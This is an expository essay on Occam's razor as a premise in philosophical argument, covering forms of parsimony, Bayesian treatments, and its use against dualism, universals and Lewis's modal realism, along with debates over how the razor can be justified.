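# Occam's Razor as a Premise in Metaphysical and Moral Argument

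## What does Occam's razor say, and what is it to use it as a premise?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, one should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. Scientists appeal to it, but philosophers rely on it especially heavily because the hypotheses they compare often agree about everything anyone could observe. A materialist, who holds that only physical things exist, and a dualist, who holds that minds are an additional, nonphysical kind of thing, may expect the same brain scans. The materialist can then object that the dualist believes in one kind of thing too many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry gives this as a typical philosophical use of the razor, along with the objection that people who believe in abstract numbers add an uncountable realm of them to the world.

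Written out, the materialist's argument has the razor as one premise among three:

1. Materialism is simpler than dualism.
2. Other things are equal between them.
3. Other things being equal, one should prefer the simpler hypothesis.

Therefore, one should prefer materialism.

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler hypothesis. "Simpler" has several senses, "equal" leaves open which things must be equal, and "prefer" could mean anything from believing a hypothesis to finding it convenient.

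### Simpler in what way?

A theory can be simpler than its rival because it includes fewer kinds of things, which philosophers call qualitative parsimony. Materialism is simpler than dualism in this sense because it includes one kind of thing rather than two. A theory can also be simpler because it includes fewer things of the same kind, which is quantitative parsimony. For example, a detective who explains a break-in with one burglar has a simpler explanation than a colleague who thinks there were two. Both are forms of ontological parsimony because they concern what exists.

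Ideological parsimony concerns the number of basic notions a theory has, which are those it uses without defining them. Someone who takes "earlier than" as basic can define "x is later than y" as "y is earlier than x". A theorist who takes both notions as basic has a larger ideology, but the two agree about which events there are. Finally, a theory can be simpler because it is shorter to state, which philosophers call syntactic simplicity, or elegance. One law for all the planets is simpler in this way than one law plus a special correction for each planet.

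These forms can conflict. When planets strayed from their predicted orbits, astronomers could either add an unseen planet, Neptune, and keep the laws of celestial mechanics, or keep the list of planets and complicate the laws. Adding Neptune enlarges the ontology but keeps the statement of the theory simpler. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine supplied the usual names for the two sides of this trade-off, ontology and ideology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such trade-offs as typical.

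Counting kinds is also harder than it looks. Is a new subatomic particle a new kind of thing if it is only a new arrangement of known sub-particles? Should a new species of spider count as heavily as a new kind of matter? Presumably not, but the razor itself doesn't settle how to classify things before counting them. Most philosophers who invoke the razor mean qualitative parsimony, and anyone who means something else should say so.

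### Other things being equal

Occam's razor is supposed to apply only when competing hypotheses are equal in respects other than simplicity, such as fit with the evidence, explanatory power and agreement with well-supported background theories. The biologist Kent Holsinger concluded that the razor applies to very few cases in practice, because competing hypotheses seldom explain the same facts equally well.

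The razor is easiest to apply to an idle posit. If one theory explains a body of data with *a*, and another explains the same data with *a* and *b*, where *b* contributes nothing to the explanation, we should drop *b*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* calls this the anti-superfluity reading of the razor and treats it as relatively uncontroversial. On the much stronger anti-quantity reading, we should prefer the theory with fewer posits even when every posit in the other theory helps explain the data. The difference matters for the argument against dualism, because dualists introduce nonphysical minds to explain conscious experience and so do not regard them as idle. A materialist who relies only on the anti-superfluity reading must first show that the physical facts explain experience just as well, which is most of the argument.

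Quarrels about what counts as idle go back to William of Ockham, the English Franciscan who gave the razor its name and died in 1347. He never wrote the famous line about not multiplying entities beyond necessity, according to the scholar Paul Vincent Spade, whom TheCollector's *What Is Ockham’s Razor?* quotes. Ockham's own careful version was that one should posit no plurality unless reason, experience or an infallible authority establishes it, as Brower-Toland (2023) translates it in *Deflecting Ockham’s Razor*. Scripture and Church teaching counted as such authority, so an article of faith could require Ockham to add to his ontology.

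Ockham's Oxford contemporary Walter Chatton replied with an opposing rule, that if three things are not enough to make an affirmative proposition true, one must posit a fourth, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Walter Chatton* (2006) points out that this rule is trivial on its own, since anyone would agree to posit as many things as the truth requires. The two men disagreed about how many things that is, and neither man's rule settles the question. Ockham thought a proposition could become true merely because something had moved or time had passed. Chatton argued that if arrangement and duration are held fixed, only a further thing could make the difference.

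### Silence and denial

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science at the University of Wisconsin, distinguishes two versions of Occam's razor. If a branch lies on the ground after a storm, and the wind is enough to explain how it got there, the razor of silence is to not assert that a squirrel was sitting in the tree, while the razor of denial is to assert that there was no squirrel. Steel (2016), in a review of Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, describes the contrast as one between agnosticism about unneeded causes and the inference that they do not exist.

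A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Say there is a 0.6 chance that the wind brought the branch down, and, independently, a 0.7 chance that a squirrel was in the tree. Then:

- "The wind did it" has probability 0.6.
- "The wind did it and there was a squirrel" has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- "The wind did it and there was no squirrel" has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

Staying silent about whether something exists is safe, because adding a claim to a hypothesis can never make the whole more probable. Denying that it exists also adds a claim, and in a park full of squirrels, denying that a squirrel is present is less likely to be true than asserting it. The axioms of probability therefore support the razor of silence but give no general support to the razor of denial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point and notes that most scientific uses of the razor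 aim at denial.

John Stuart Mill gave what is probably a better reason not to assert a posit that explains nothing. Evidence supports a posit only to the extent that the posit helps explain the evidence, so such a posit gets no support. Concluding that it is false requires a further reason, such as grounds for thinking that it would have left traces we don't find, or that things of its kind are rare.

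Psychologists have used both the razor of denial and the razor of silence. In an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sober cites C. Lloyd Morgan, who proposed that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one suffices to explain its behavior. Morgan meant that one should deny the higher faculty. B. F. Skinner's methodological behaviorism left inner states out of psychology without denying that they exist. A materialist who wants to conclude that there are no nonphysical minds needs the razor of denial. The razor of silence supports only the conclusion that nobody has yet given a reason to believe in them, which some dualists could accept.

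### A mark of truth or a convenience?

The word "prefer" is also ambiguous. On an epistemic reading of the razor, simplicity makes a theory more likely to be true, which philosophers express by calling simplicity truth-conducive. On a pragmatic reading, the simpler theory is better to work with, whether or not it is true. For example, a navigator may use a model in which the stars turn around a stationary Earth because it makes the calculations easier, without believing that the model is true.

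The pragmatic razor is easier to defend but justifies less. In a public lecture that PBS Wisconsin recorded, Sober granted that simple theories are more beautiful and easier to understand and remember, but he set this aside as off topic because these are facts about us and the hard question concerns the world. Convenience is an especially weak defense of ontological parsimony. A short theory is clearly handy, but it is much less clear what practical trouble an extra kind of entity causes. As with Neptune, an extra entity may make the theory easier to state and use.

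Not everyone separates the two readings. Quine held that practical advantages are themselves rational grounds for choosing a theory. Still, the razor threatens dualism only on the epistemic reading, because a dualist can admit that materialism is the more convenient working assumption for a neuroscientist.

### Where simplicity can enter

If simplicity makes a hypothesis more likely to be true, it should be possible to say where in the reckoning it does so. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has just two places for it. Let H1 and H2 be rival hypotheses and E the evidence. In odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) entry sets out among several equivalent versions, the theorem is:

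P(H1 given E) / P(H2 given E) = (P(H1) / P(H2)) × (P(E given H1) / P(E given H2))

P(H1), the prior probability of H1, is how probable H1 is before one takes E into account. P(E given H1), the likelihood of H1, is how probable E is if H1 is true. So the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

The word "likelihood" is misleading because "likely" and "probable" mean the same in ordinary English. In the lecture, Sober gives the example of a noise from the attic and the hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there. If they were, a noise would be very probable, so the hypothesis has a high likelihood. But it is still extremely improbable, because its prior probability is tiny.

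In the detective example, H1 is one burglar and H2 is two. Suppose that in this town's police records lone burglars outnumber pairs by four to one, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 for H1. The detective first finds a broken window, which is equally probable on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Then the detective finds two different sets of muddy footprints. Say the probability of that is 0.1 if there was one burglar (the other prints might be the owner's) and 0.8 if there were two. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.8, or 1/8, and the new odds are 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. H2, the less parsimonious hypothesis, is now twice as probable as H1.

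Before the footprints turned up, the hypotheses predicted the evidence equally well. That is roughly what "other things being equal" means in probabilistic terms, and in that situation any preference for the simpler hypothesis rests entirely on the priors. Here the priors came from police records, so nobody had to assume that the world favors small numbers. Sober makes the same observation in *Let's razor Ockham's razor* about a randomly chosen patient with a red rash. The prior probability of measles is how common measles is in the population, which can be checked. A theory like Newton's account of gravity has no such population, and Sober doubts that such theories always have well-defined priors. He uses the theorem as a reminder of what has to be weighed, not as a way to calculate numbers. Materialism and dualism seem at least as badly placed as Newton's theory, since we can't survey many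 universes to see how often minds are physical.

### A rule of thumb or a starting point?

That leaves the third premise, the razor itself. There are two quite different answers to a critic who asks why anyone should accept it.

On one view, held by Sober, the razor is a derived rule of thumb that works, where it does, because of something else. Sober discusses the biologist George C. Williams, who in 1966 considered why flying fish fall back into the water. Williams observed that fish are heavier than air, so there is no need to suppose that they evolved a special adaptation for coming down, and he took this explanation to be better because it was simpler. Sober thinks simplicity is irrelevant here because biology already gives a reason to doubt the adaptation. Natural selection needs variation to work on, so heaviness could be an adaptation only if some ancestral population had included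 fish that were lighter than air, which there is ample room to doubt. On this view, no single razor holds across all subjects, and a critic may always ask which background facts connect simplicity with truth in the case at hand.

The other reply is that the razor is a foundational premise: other arguments start from it, and it does not rest on an argument from anything more basic. The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne calls it "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for truth", where "a priori" means that we do not learn it from experience. Calling a premise foundational describes its place in the order of reasons, and the premise may still be uncertain or even false. An undefended premise need not be foundational, since a speaker may skip the argument because the audience already agrees. In 2001 Sober allowed that the question why simplicity should count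 might have no non-circular answer, just as "why be rational?" might have none, though his later work presses for a local justification in each case.

Whether anyone can defend the razor without presupposing it is a hard question, but the two replies lead to different kinds of dispute. If the razor is a derived rule, people who disagree about it can examine the background facts. If it is foundational, they have nothing more basic to examine, and someone who rejects it may seem to have withdrawn from the debate. The common-ground charge is that a person who rejects the razor, or principles like it, leaves no shared basis for rational debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests in *A Priori* (2007) that perhaps one cannot argue anything to a debater who has not accepted the razor, "just as you cannot argue anything to a rock".

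## How is the razor used to choose between metaphysical hypotheses?

Many arguments in metaphysics rest on the razor, so a philosopher who gave it up would lose a lot. Three well-known ones concern sensations, properties and possible worlds, and they rely on different views of what the razor requires us to count.

### Sensations and brain processes

In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations, such as aches and after-images, are processes in the brain. He resisted the view that they are nonphysical "mainly because of Occam's razor" (reprinted in MIT's *J.J.C. Smart, "Sensations and brain processes"*, 2015). Science seemed to him to be on its way to explaining everything else about organisms in physical terms, and he could not believe that sensations would be the one exception.

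The rival that Smart considers at the end of the paper is epiphenomenalism, a form of dualism on which brain processes produce nonphysical sensations that cause nothing themselves. Smart held that no conceivable experiment could decide between this view and his own. His argument is roughly this:

1. No philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism.
2. Dualism and the brain-process theory are equally consistent with the facts.
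3. Dualism adds nonphysical sensations to the world, along with a large number of basic laws that link them to brain processes.
4. When two theories are otherwise equal, we should prefer the more parsimonious and simpler one.

Therefore, we should accept the brain-process theory.

A dualist does not weaken premise 3 by saying that sensations are merely correlated with brain processes, because only two different things can be correlated. As Smart says, we can correlate footprints with a burglar but not the burglar with himself. If an ache is a brain process, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge, there are not two things for a law to connect.

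Smart called the dualist's sensations "nomological danglers" because they are attached to the network of physical laws but play no part in it. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but only about simple constituents such as particles. A basic law that tied an ache to an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike any other in science.

Smart compared dualism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that the Earth came into being about 4000 B.C. with the fossils already in its rocks. Nothing we could dig up would refute this theory. Smart rejected it because it leaves millions of facts, such as the shape of pterodactyl bones, unexplained.

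Gosse's world seems to contain fewer things than the geologists' world, since no living pterodactyl ever flew in it. But the razor counts against his hypothesis because it leaves so many facts unexplained, and much of Smart's case against dualism rests on the same objection. A dualist who replaced the many linking laws with a single elegant one would still posit an extra kind of thing, but would have answered a good part of the argument.

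Smart spends most of his paper on premise 1. He thinks the strongest objection is that, even if an after-image experience is a brain process, we identify it by how it feels, and the physical description leaves that out. This would bring back dualism about properties. Smart replies that a person who reports an orange after-image is saying only that something is going on like what goes on when they really see an orange in good light, which mentions no nonphysical property. But this reply requires that we can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and Smart admits he isn't sure we can. If we can't, dualism explains something that his theory doesn't, and the two theories no longer explain the facts equally well. Whether the razor carries any evidential weight when they do is a separate question.

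### Do universals earn their place?

A red house, a red rose and a red sunset are all red. Realists about universals conclude that there is a further thing, redness, which all of them share. Nominalists deny it. Quine (1948) gives the realist's side to an invented philosopher called McX, who finds it obvious that red things have something in common. Quine grants that there are red houses, roses and sunsets, but denies that they have anything in common "except as a popular and misleading manner of speaking". The argument can be set out like this:

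1. We can say everything we need to say about red things without saying that there is such a thing as redness.
2. Adding redness does not help to explain why those things are red.
3. We should not posit things that we neither need for stating the truth nor gain any explanation from.

Therefore, we should not posit redness.

Premise 1 depends on a test for what exists according to a theory. According to Quine, a theory is committed to the things that words like "something" and "everything" must range over if the theory is to be true. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs but not whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" requires species, unless we can say the same thing without mentioning them. "There are prime numbers larger than a million" requires numbers. So we have reason to accept an entity when we can't state what we believe without it. Quine did not think this test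 excluded everything abstract. He described mathematics as "up to its neck" in commitments to abstract things, and was willing to call them a useful myth so far as they simplify physics.

On premise 2, the nominalist treats it as a basic fact that the rose is red. This looks like the sort of unexplained fact that Smart held against dualism. But the realist seems to have the same problem. If the rose is red because it has redness, we can ask why it has redness, and the realist will also have to leave some fact unexplained. In *Ontic questions*, a handout on Quine's paper, Sider calls universals "idle wheels" for this reason.

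A realist can answer that universals have uses beyond explaining why roses are red. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the American philosopher David Lewis was unconvinced by the argument from many red things to one redness, but he asked whether universals could help with other topics, including duplication, laws of nature, causation and the content of thought. If they can, premise 2 is true but too narrow, and the nominalist has to show that universals aren't needed for anything else either.

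Premise 3 is the safest part of the argument because it is the anti-superfluity reading of the razor. But it supports only taking no position on whether universals exist, while nominalists deny that they do.

### Many worlds of one kind

There are no talking donkeys, but there might have been. Philosophers often explain such claims by saying that something is possible if it is true in some possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. Lewis thought these worlds literally exist, a view he called modal realism. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker 2014) describes this as the view that our whole cosmos is one of a vast number of worlds with no causal or spatiotemporal connection to one another. In some of them donkeys talk, and those donkeys are as concrete as ours. According to deRosset (2023), Lewis said that people often responded to this view with an incredulous stare.

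One might expect the razor to dispose of this view at once. Lewis's reply, in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, was that it depends on what we count. He accepted qualitative parsimony, but wrote, "I recognise no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". His defense then goes:

1. Extra kinds of thing count against a theory, but extra things of the same kind do not.
2. Everyone already believes in one world, ours.
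3. Other worlds are more things of that kind, "differing not in kind but only in what goes on at them".

Therefore, the other worlds do not count against modal realism.

Lewis can be read as making either this argument or a weaker one, on which the extra worlds count against his theory but its benefits outweigh them. Oberlin College's *Modal Realism* presents him as making the weaker argument, accepting more things but not more kinds of thing. Metaphysical Values (2012), a philosophy blog, distinguishes the two. On the stronger argument, the extra worlds aren't even a defeasible reason to reject the theory. If that is right, Lewis's critics need an objection other than parsimony, but if number counts even a little, Lewis has to show that the benefits outweigh an enormous number of worlds.

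Premise 3 is also open to attack. *On Quantitative and Qualitative Parsimony* argues that one must already believe in modal realism to accept the premise, because only a modal realist thinks that positing nonactual worlds adds no new kind of thing to the ontology. Someone who uses "the world" to mean everything there is, for example, will regard a second world as a very strange new thing rather than one more of a familiar kind.

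Another difficulty is that even if Lewis's worlds are all of one kind, they contain things of every possible kind. Suppose nonphysical minds are possible but our world has none. On Lewis's view, some other world contains them, so they exist. If we count kinds across all worlds, a modal realist who is a materialist about our world still has to include Smart's danglers.

### Does the number matter?

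Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, set out to refute Lewis's first premise with a case from physics. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists found that in beta decay, when an atomic nucleus emits an electron, the nucleus loses more energy than the electron carries away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen neutral particle carries off the rest, and Enrico Fermi developed the idea into the theory of the neutrino.

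Two neutrinos per decay, each carrying half the missing energy, would also have accounted for it, as would three or seventeen million. All of these theories add one new kind of particle, so qualitative parsimony can't distinguish between them, and no experiment known at the time could either. Yet Pauli and Fermi worked with one neutrino per decay, and Nolan predicts that they would have given a serious proposal of seventeen million "short shrift".

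If the number of things a hypothesis posits were irrelevant, Nolan adds, Pauli and Fermi should have suspended judgment about how many neutrinos each decay produced. They didn't, and it seems wrong to fault them for it. Nolan doesn't say how much weight number should have, or whether the preference for fewer things depends on something more basic.

Jansson and Tallant, in their own *Quantitative Parsimony*, try to explain what justifies the preference for fewer entities. They use the philosopher Alan Baker's simplified version of the case. Beta decay also seemed to lose half a unit of spin, a particle's built-in angular momentum. Let H1 be the hypothesis that each decay emits one neutrino with spin 1/2, and H2 that it emits two with spin 1/4 each. Both account for the missing half unit. But if spin-1/4 particles existed, we would expect to detect one on its own eventually, and nobody has.

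For illustration, suppose that H1 and H2 start out equally probable. Suppose also that, if H2 is true, there is a 0.1 chance that some law prevents the two particles from ever appearing singly, and that without such a law someone would have detected one on its own. Then our evidence, including the failure to detect one on its own, has probability 1 on H1 and 0.1 on H2, so H1 ends up ten times as probable as H2.

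A defender of H2 can build the law into the hypothesis, so that it predicts the evidence as well as H1 does. But the expanded hypothesis has only a tenth of the prior probability of H2, because it includes an additional claim, so H1 is still ten times as probable. The disadvantage is now in the prior instead of the likelihood. If physicists had independent grounds for putting the chance of such a law at 0.9, the ratio would shrink to 10 to 9, which seems right.

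Jansson and Tallant find the same pattern in two other cases. In the early nineteenth century Amedeo Avogadro explained why two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam by supposing that each gas molecule contains two atoms. Four atoms per molecule would also have worked. But with two atoms the reaction could have produced one or two volumes of steam, whereas with four it could have produced one, two or four. If we treat the possible outcomes as equally probable, the observed two volumes had a probability of 1/2 on the two-atom hypothesis and 1/3 on the four-atom hypothesis. In the second case, a pair of unseen planets could have disturbed Uranus in the same way as Neptune, but only if their masses and orbits happened to produce the same pull as a single body.

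They apply their principle only to hypotheses that compete to explain the same fact against the same background knowledge, so they do not conclude that a smaller universe is always more probable. An earlier collapse of the universe, for example, would mean fewer beta decays and so fewer neutrinos, but even if everyone agreed that the universe will eventually collapse, this would be no reason to expect it to collapse early. Even among competing hypotheses, they don't claim that one neutrino is generally more probable than "some number greater than one".

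This defense seems hard to turn against Lewis. It gives us reason to reject a second neutrino because the particle should have left traces that nobody has found, or else would need an extra law to explain why it left none. Lewis's worlds are isolated from ours, so we should expect no traces of them. Nolan's argument may still work against Lewis, since someone who finds seventeen million neutrinos extravagant may find countless worlds extravagant too. But that objection rests on an intuition about physical hypotheses that were otherwise equal, and Lewis denied that rival theories were otherwise equal to his.

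### More things or more basic notions

Lewis defended his possible worlds against the razor mainly by arguing that they reduce a theory's "ideology", the stock of notions it must take as basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* explains that he did not want to leave "possibly" and "necessarily" undefined. With enough worlds, he could define both in terms of what some or all worlds contain. Someone who rejects the worlds has a smaller ontology but will probably have to take at least one of the two words as basic.

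Other philosophers make the opposite exchange, positing fewer objects but relying on additional ways of talking about them. Compositional nihilists say that there are no composite objects, such as tables, but only simples (things without parts) arranged in various ways. *A Puzzle About Parsimony* (Finocchiaro 2020) considers the sentence "Some composite objects are larger than other composite objects", which seems true. The nihilist can replace it with a sentence saying that some simples arranged in the manner of a composite object are larger than some others. This requires a way of talking about several simples at once without treating them as one more thing.

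"Some composite objects are in contact only with one another" is harder for the nihilist to paraphrase. It is about several composite objects together, so the nihilist needs a way of talking about pluralities of pluralities. The resulting theory has one fewer kind of thing but a more complicated logic, which the nihilist has to take as basic. Even here it isn't obvious who has the simpler ideology, since Theodore Sider defends nihilism on the ground that it lets us do without the notion of a part.

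Finocchiaro thinks many metaphysicians apply parsimony inconsistently when they judge such exchanges. They want to minimize kinds of thing and kinds of basic notion, but see no point in minimizing the number of basic notions within a kind. For example, we can define "overlaps" as "has a part in common with", or start from "overlaps" and define "is a part of". Choosing only one as basic seems arbitrary, so many philosophers are content to keep both.

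On Quine's test, a theory posits a kind of thing by using a term that applies to things of that kind, so removing composite objects from a theory means removing the term "composite object". Anyone who wants fewer kinds of thing therefore already wants fewer basic terms, at least among the terms that introduce kinds. If they want fewer kinds because a world with less structure is more probable, it is unclear why an extra term like "overlaps", which introduces no kind, shouldn't also count against a theory.

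Finocchiaro describes three possible responses. One can reject Quine's test and say that a theory is committed only to whatever makes its sentences true, which for sentences about tables might be simples (objects without parts). One can look for a principled difference between the terms that count and those that don't. Or one can accept that the number of basic terms matters too. Finocchiaro prefers the third, but admits that he has no idea how to choose between "overlaps" and "is a part of" as the basic term. This admission damages his position only if simplicity is supposed to settle every choice, since a correct principle can still leave some choices undecided.

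### Counting only fundamental things

Jonathan Schaffer proposes a different change to what the razor counts. Some things seem to depend on others, as a table depends on its particles. Things that depend on nothing else are fundamental, and the rest are derivative. Schaffer would replace the razor with his "Laser", which forbids multiplying fundamental entities without necessity but sets no limit on derivative ones. Under the Laser, a theory that already includes particles is no less parsimonious for including the tables that depend on them. The change also helps Schaffer's own priority monism, the view that the whole cosmos is the only fundamental thing and everything else depends on it.

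His main example concerns two imaginary scientists. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that 10 types of string, in various combinations, make up all 100. Feng's theory is clearly an advance, yet it contains 110 types of thing to Esther's 100. If we count only fundamental types, Feng's theory is simpler, with 10 types to Esther's 100.

Baron and Tallant reply in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity* that other things are not equal here, because Feng's theory is also deeper and more unified, and those advantages can outweigh the ten extra types. They then reverse the case. Charlie's theory has 10 types of string that make up 100 types of particle, and Zibeon shows that the same 10 strings need make up only 20 types of particle to explain as much. Zibeon's theory looks better, but the Laser ranks the two equally. If Schaffer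 answers that Zibeon's theory wins on unity, the defender of the razor can say the same about Feng's.

Schaffer could still insist that Feng's strings don't seem to count against the theory at all, even as an outweighed drawback. Thunder (2021), in *There is no reason to replace the Razor with the Laser*, suggests that the story creates this impression by describing Feng's work as a discovery made in a moment of genius. We take it for granted that the strings exist, and so that it was necessary to posit them. Without the praise, the story just compares a theory with 100 fundamental types to one with 10 fundamental and 100 derivative types, and people will choose between them by the principle they already hold.

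The metaphysician Karen Bennett uses probability theory to argue for the Laser. Let F be a set of claims about fundamental things and NF a set of claims about derivative ones. Theory T− consists of F and the claim that only the fundamental things exist. Theory T+ consists of F and NF, and according to T+ the fundamental things guarantee the derivative ones, so F entails NF. Whenever A entails B, P(A) = P(A and B). For example, an animal is exactly as likely to be a spaniel as to be both a spaniel and a dog. So according to T+, adding NF to F does not make the theory less probable.

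Thunder accepts the theorem but denies that NF therefore has no effect on the theory's probability. If A entails B, the probability of A already reflects any improbability in B. A theory that entails a contradiction has probability 0 even if nobody has written the contradiction down. So a defender of the razor can say, for example, that F has a probability of 0.7 if it doesn't entail that there are derivative things, and 0.6 if it does. In the second case P(F) = P(F and NF) = 0.6, as the theorem requires, but the derivative things have still lowered the theory's probability.

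This shows that the razor is consistent with the theorem, but not that derivative things lower the probability, which is what the two sides disagree about. Bennett's argument also has a gap. The theorem compares F with F and NF, but T− goes beyond F by denying that there is anything else. As with the squirrel in the storm, denying an entity is different from saying nothing about it. If F entails NF, then T− is impossible and can't be as probable as T+. If we are unsure whether F entails NF, we need some way to weigh the two theories, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

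Baron and Tallant also argue that the Laser conflicts with scientific practice. In one of their examples, biologists in the 1950s wanted to explain why regions separated by natural barriers have different species, and why there are exceptions such as Madeira, which shares 40 percent of its native species with North Africa across some 400 miles of sea. Followers of Darwin and Wallace appealed to migration, evolution and the occasional lucky crossing. Léon Croizat added moving landmasses, and critics objected to the new kind of entity. Tectonic plates are not fundamental, so the Laser gives no grounds for that objection.

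The example is awkward for the razor because Croizat turned out to be right about the moving landmasses. It shows that scientists count derivative entities, but not that they should. Avogadro's atoms are a better example, since atoms are not fundamental either and the smaller number was correct.

Schaffer also argues by analogy with ideology, the notions a theory uses. Only basic notions count against a theory, not defined ones, so only fundamental things should count against it too. Thunder replies that defined notions don't count because replacing them with their definitions leaves us with the same theory, and a theory can't be more probable than itself. For example, we can replace "overlap" with "have a part in common" throughout a theory without changing it. But if we remove derivative things, such as tables, and keep only simples arranged like tables, we get a different theory, one that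 a compositional nihilist could accept.

### Which simplicity?

Several of the earlier verdicts change when we change what we count. Smart would object that the view that sensations are distinct from brain processes but wholly dependent on them adds an extra kind of thing. The Laser doesn't count such sensations against the view, which leaves only basic linking laws, if there are any, to object to. The nihilist's case for doing without tables also fails, since the Laser gives us no reason to eliminate them. Modal realism does very badly if we count things and well if we count basic notions. If we count kinds, the result depends on whether we include the inhabitants of the other worlds.

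Quine noted in 1948 that simplicity can present "a double or multiple standard". He compared a scheme that contains only momentary experiences with one that contains physical objects. The first needs the fewest concepts to report what we experience. The second greatly simplifies the overall story, because when we see something round and later see something round again, we can say that we saw one penny twice. Quine recommended developing both schemes. Anyone who wants to use the razor to choose between them must first argue for one standard of simplicity on grounds other than the razor.

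## Can the razor be defended without assuming it?

Even if philosophers agreed on what to count, they would still need a reason to think a theory with less of it is more likely to be true. The obvious reason is the razor's good record in science, but it is hard to treat that record as evidence for the razor without already using the razor.

### Where reasons run out

Suppose you believe that one burglar broke into a house, and someone asks why. You answer that one burglar is enough to explain the evidence, and that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. They can ask why you believe that, and ask again about each reason you give. You can keep giving new reasons forever, return to a reason you have already given, or stop at a claim for which you give no reason.

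An endless series of reasons is not a realistic defense of the razor, because the series eventually becomes circular. You might support the razor by citing the success of science, support that success by citing accurate predictions, and support their accuracy by citing what people saw and wrote down. Someone could then ask why you trust eyesight and memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out that we don't have infinitely many sources of belief, so sooner or later we must rely on one we have already used.

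A circular argument for the razor seems to give it no support, since any claim could support itself that way. Accepting the razor without a reason has a similar drawback, because it is not clear why someone else may not accept astrology without one. A defender of the razor therefore has to show either that some circular arguments are harmless or that it is more reasonable to accept the razor without a reason than to accept astrology without one.

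### The record of science

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, sets out the argument from the record of science roughly like this:

1. Science has been very good at finding truths.
2. The best explanation of this is that the scientific method tends to lead to the truth.
3. So the scientific method probably does tend to lead to the truth.
4. Preferring simpler theories is a central part of that method.

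Therefore, simplicity is probably a sign of truth.

Huemer finds two places where the argument may already rely on simplicity. The first is premise 1. Theories that posit atoms make accurate predictions, but so would a theory on which there are no atoms and everything we observe happens as if there were. If we reject this rival because atoms are the simpler explanation, we have used the razor to establish that science found a truth. The second is the step from 2 to 3, where we infer that something is true because it is the best explanation. If "best" partly means "simplest", that inference relies on the razor too.

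The argument also works only if the razor contributed to the success. A champion runner may wear lucky socks in every race, but the socks don't explain the medals. One standard example of the razor at work is the rejection of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light waves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Einstein's special relativity had other advantages over the ether theory of Lorentz and Poincaré. The ether theory relied on several ad hoc corrections, and it implied that distance measurements were strictly correct only at rest relative to the ether and that nobody could detect motion relative to it. We can't tell from this case how much leaving out the ether counted in relativity's favor.

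The track-record argument relies on the same method of forming beliefs that it is meant to support, although its conclusion is not one of its premises. The American philosopher William Alston called this subtler kind of circularity "epistemic circularity". He thought we could not avoid it when defending any of our basic sources of belief, including perception and memory. To test eyesight, for example, we could take a sample of things that people have seen and check how many were really there, but we would have to look again to find out. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this procedure to asking a man whether he is honest.

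### A rival that fits the record

Suppose the simpler theory has usually turned out to be true. In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky offers a rival principle, that the razor works up to October 8, 2007, and then stops working. In early October 2007, all the evidence for the razor fitted this rival equally well.

Let H1 be the hypothesis that the razor always works and H2 the hypothesis that it works until tomorrow and then stops. Both predict every success so far, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the odds between them start out even, they are still even after a thousand successes. To favor H1 we must give it a higher prior probability, and the natural reason to do so is that it is simpler.

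Suppose the simpler theory has won twenty contests out of twenty. If simplicity had nothing to do with truth, and the simpler theory had a 1/2 chance of winning each contest, the probability of this record would be 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. So if we can establish the wins without using the razor, they are strong evidence that simplicity was connected to truth in those cases. But we can't tell from them whether the connection holds in other cases, because H2 predicts the same twenty wins.

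One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the record could rule out H2, because hypotheses with arbitrary exceptions, such as a date on which everything changes, have generally done badly. But "avoid arbitrary exceptions" is itself a version of the razor, and the record fits equally well with a rival rule that works until tomorrow and then fails. Calling H1 more "reasonable" doesn't help either. As Yudkowsky says, someone could also call a complicated set of priors "reasonable" when, on those priors, the razor has worked in every test so far but will fail in future ones.

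### Trusting a reliable method

Externalists about knowledge hold that a belief can be justified by a fact that the believer cannot demonstrate. On the version Alston defended, a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source. If the razor is reliable, then scientists who used it to conclude that atoms exist have a justified belief, and so do people who infer that the scientific method leads to the truth. The track-record argument can then give us knowledge of its conclusion, even if nobody has first established that the razor is reliable.

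Alston explained that this is unsatisfying because, if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a crystal gazer can also use its record to show that it is. The answer doesn't tell us which methods to trust, which is what we wanted to know, and Alston compared it to offering "a stone instead of bread".

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrates the problem with the example of Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge, although she has no reason to think so. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Each step uses a reliable process, yet it seems absurd that she could learn that the gauge is reliable without ever checking the tank.

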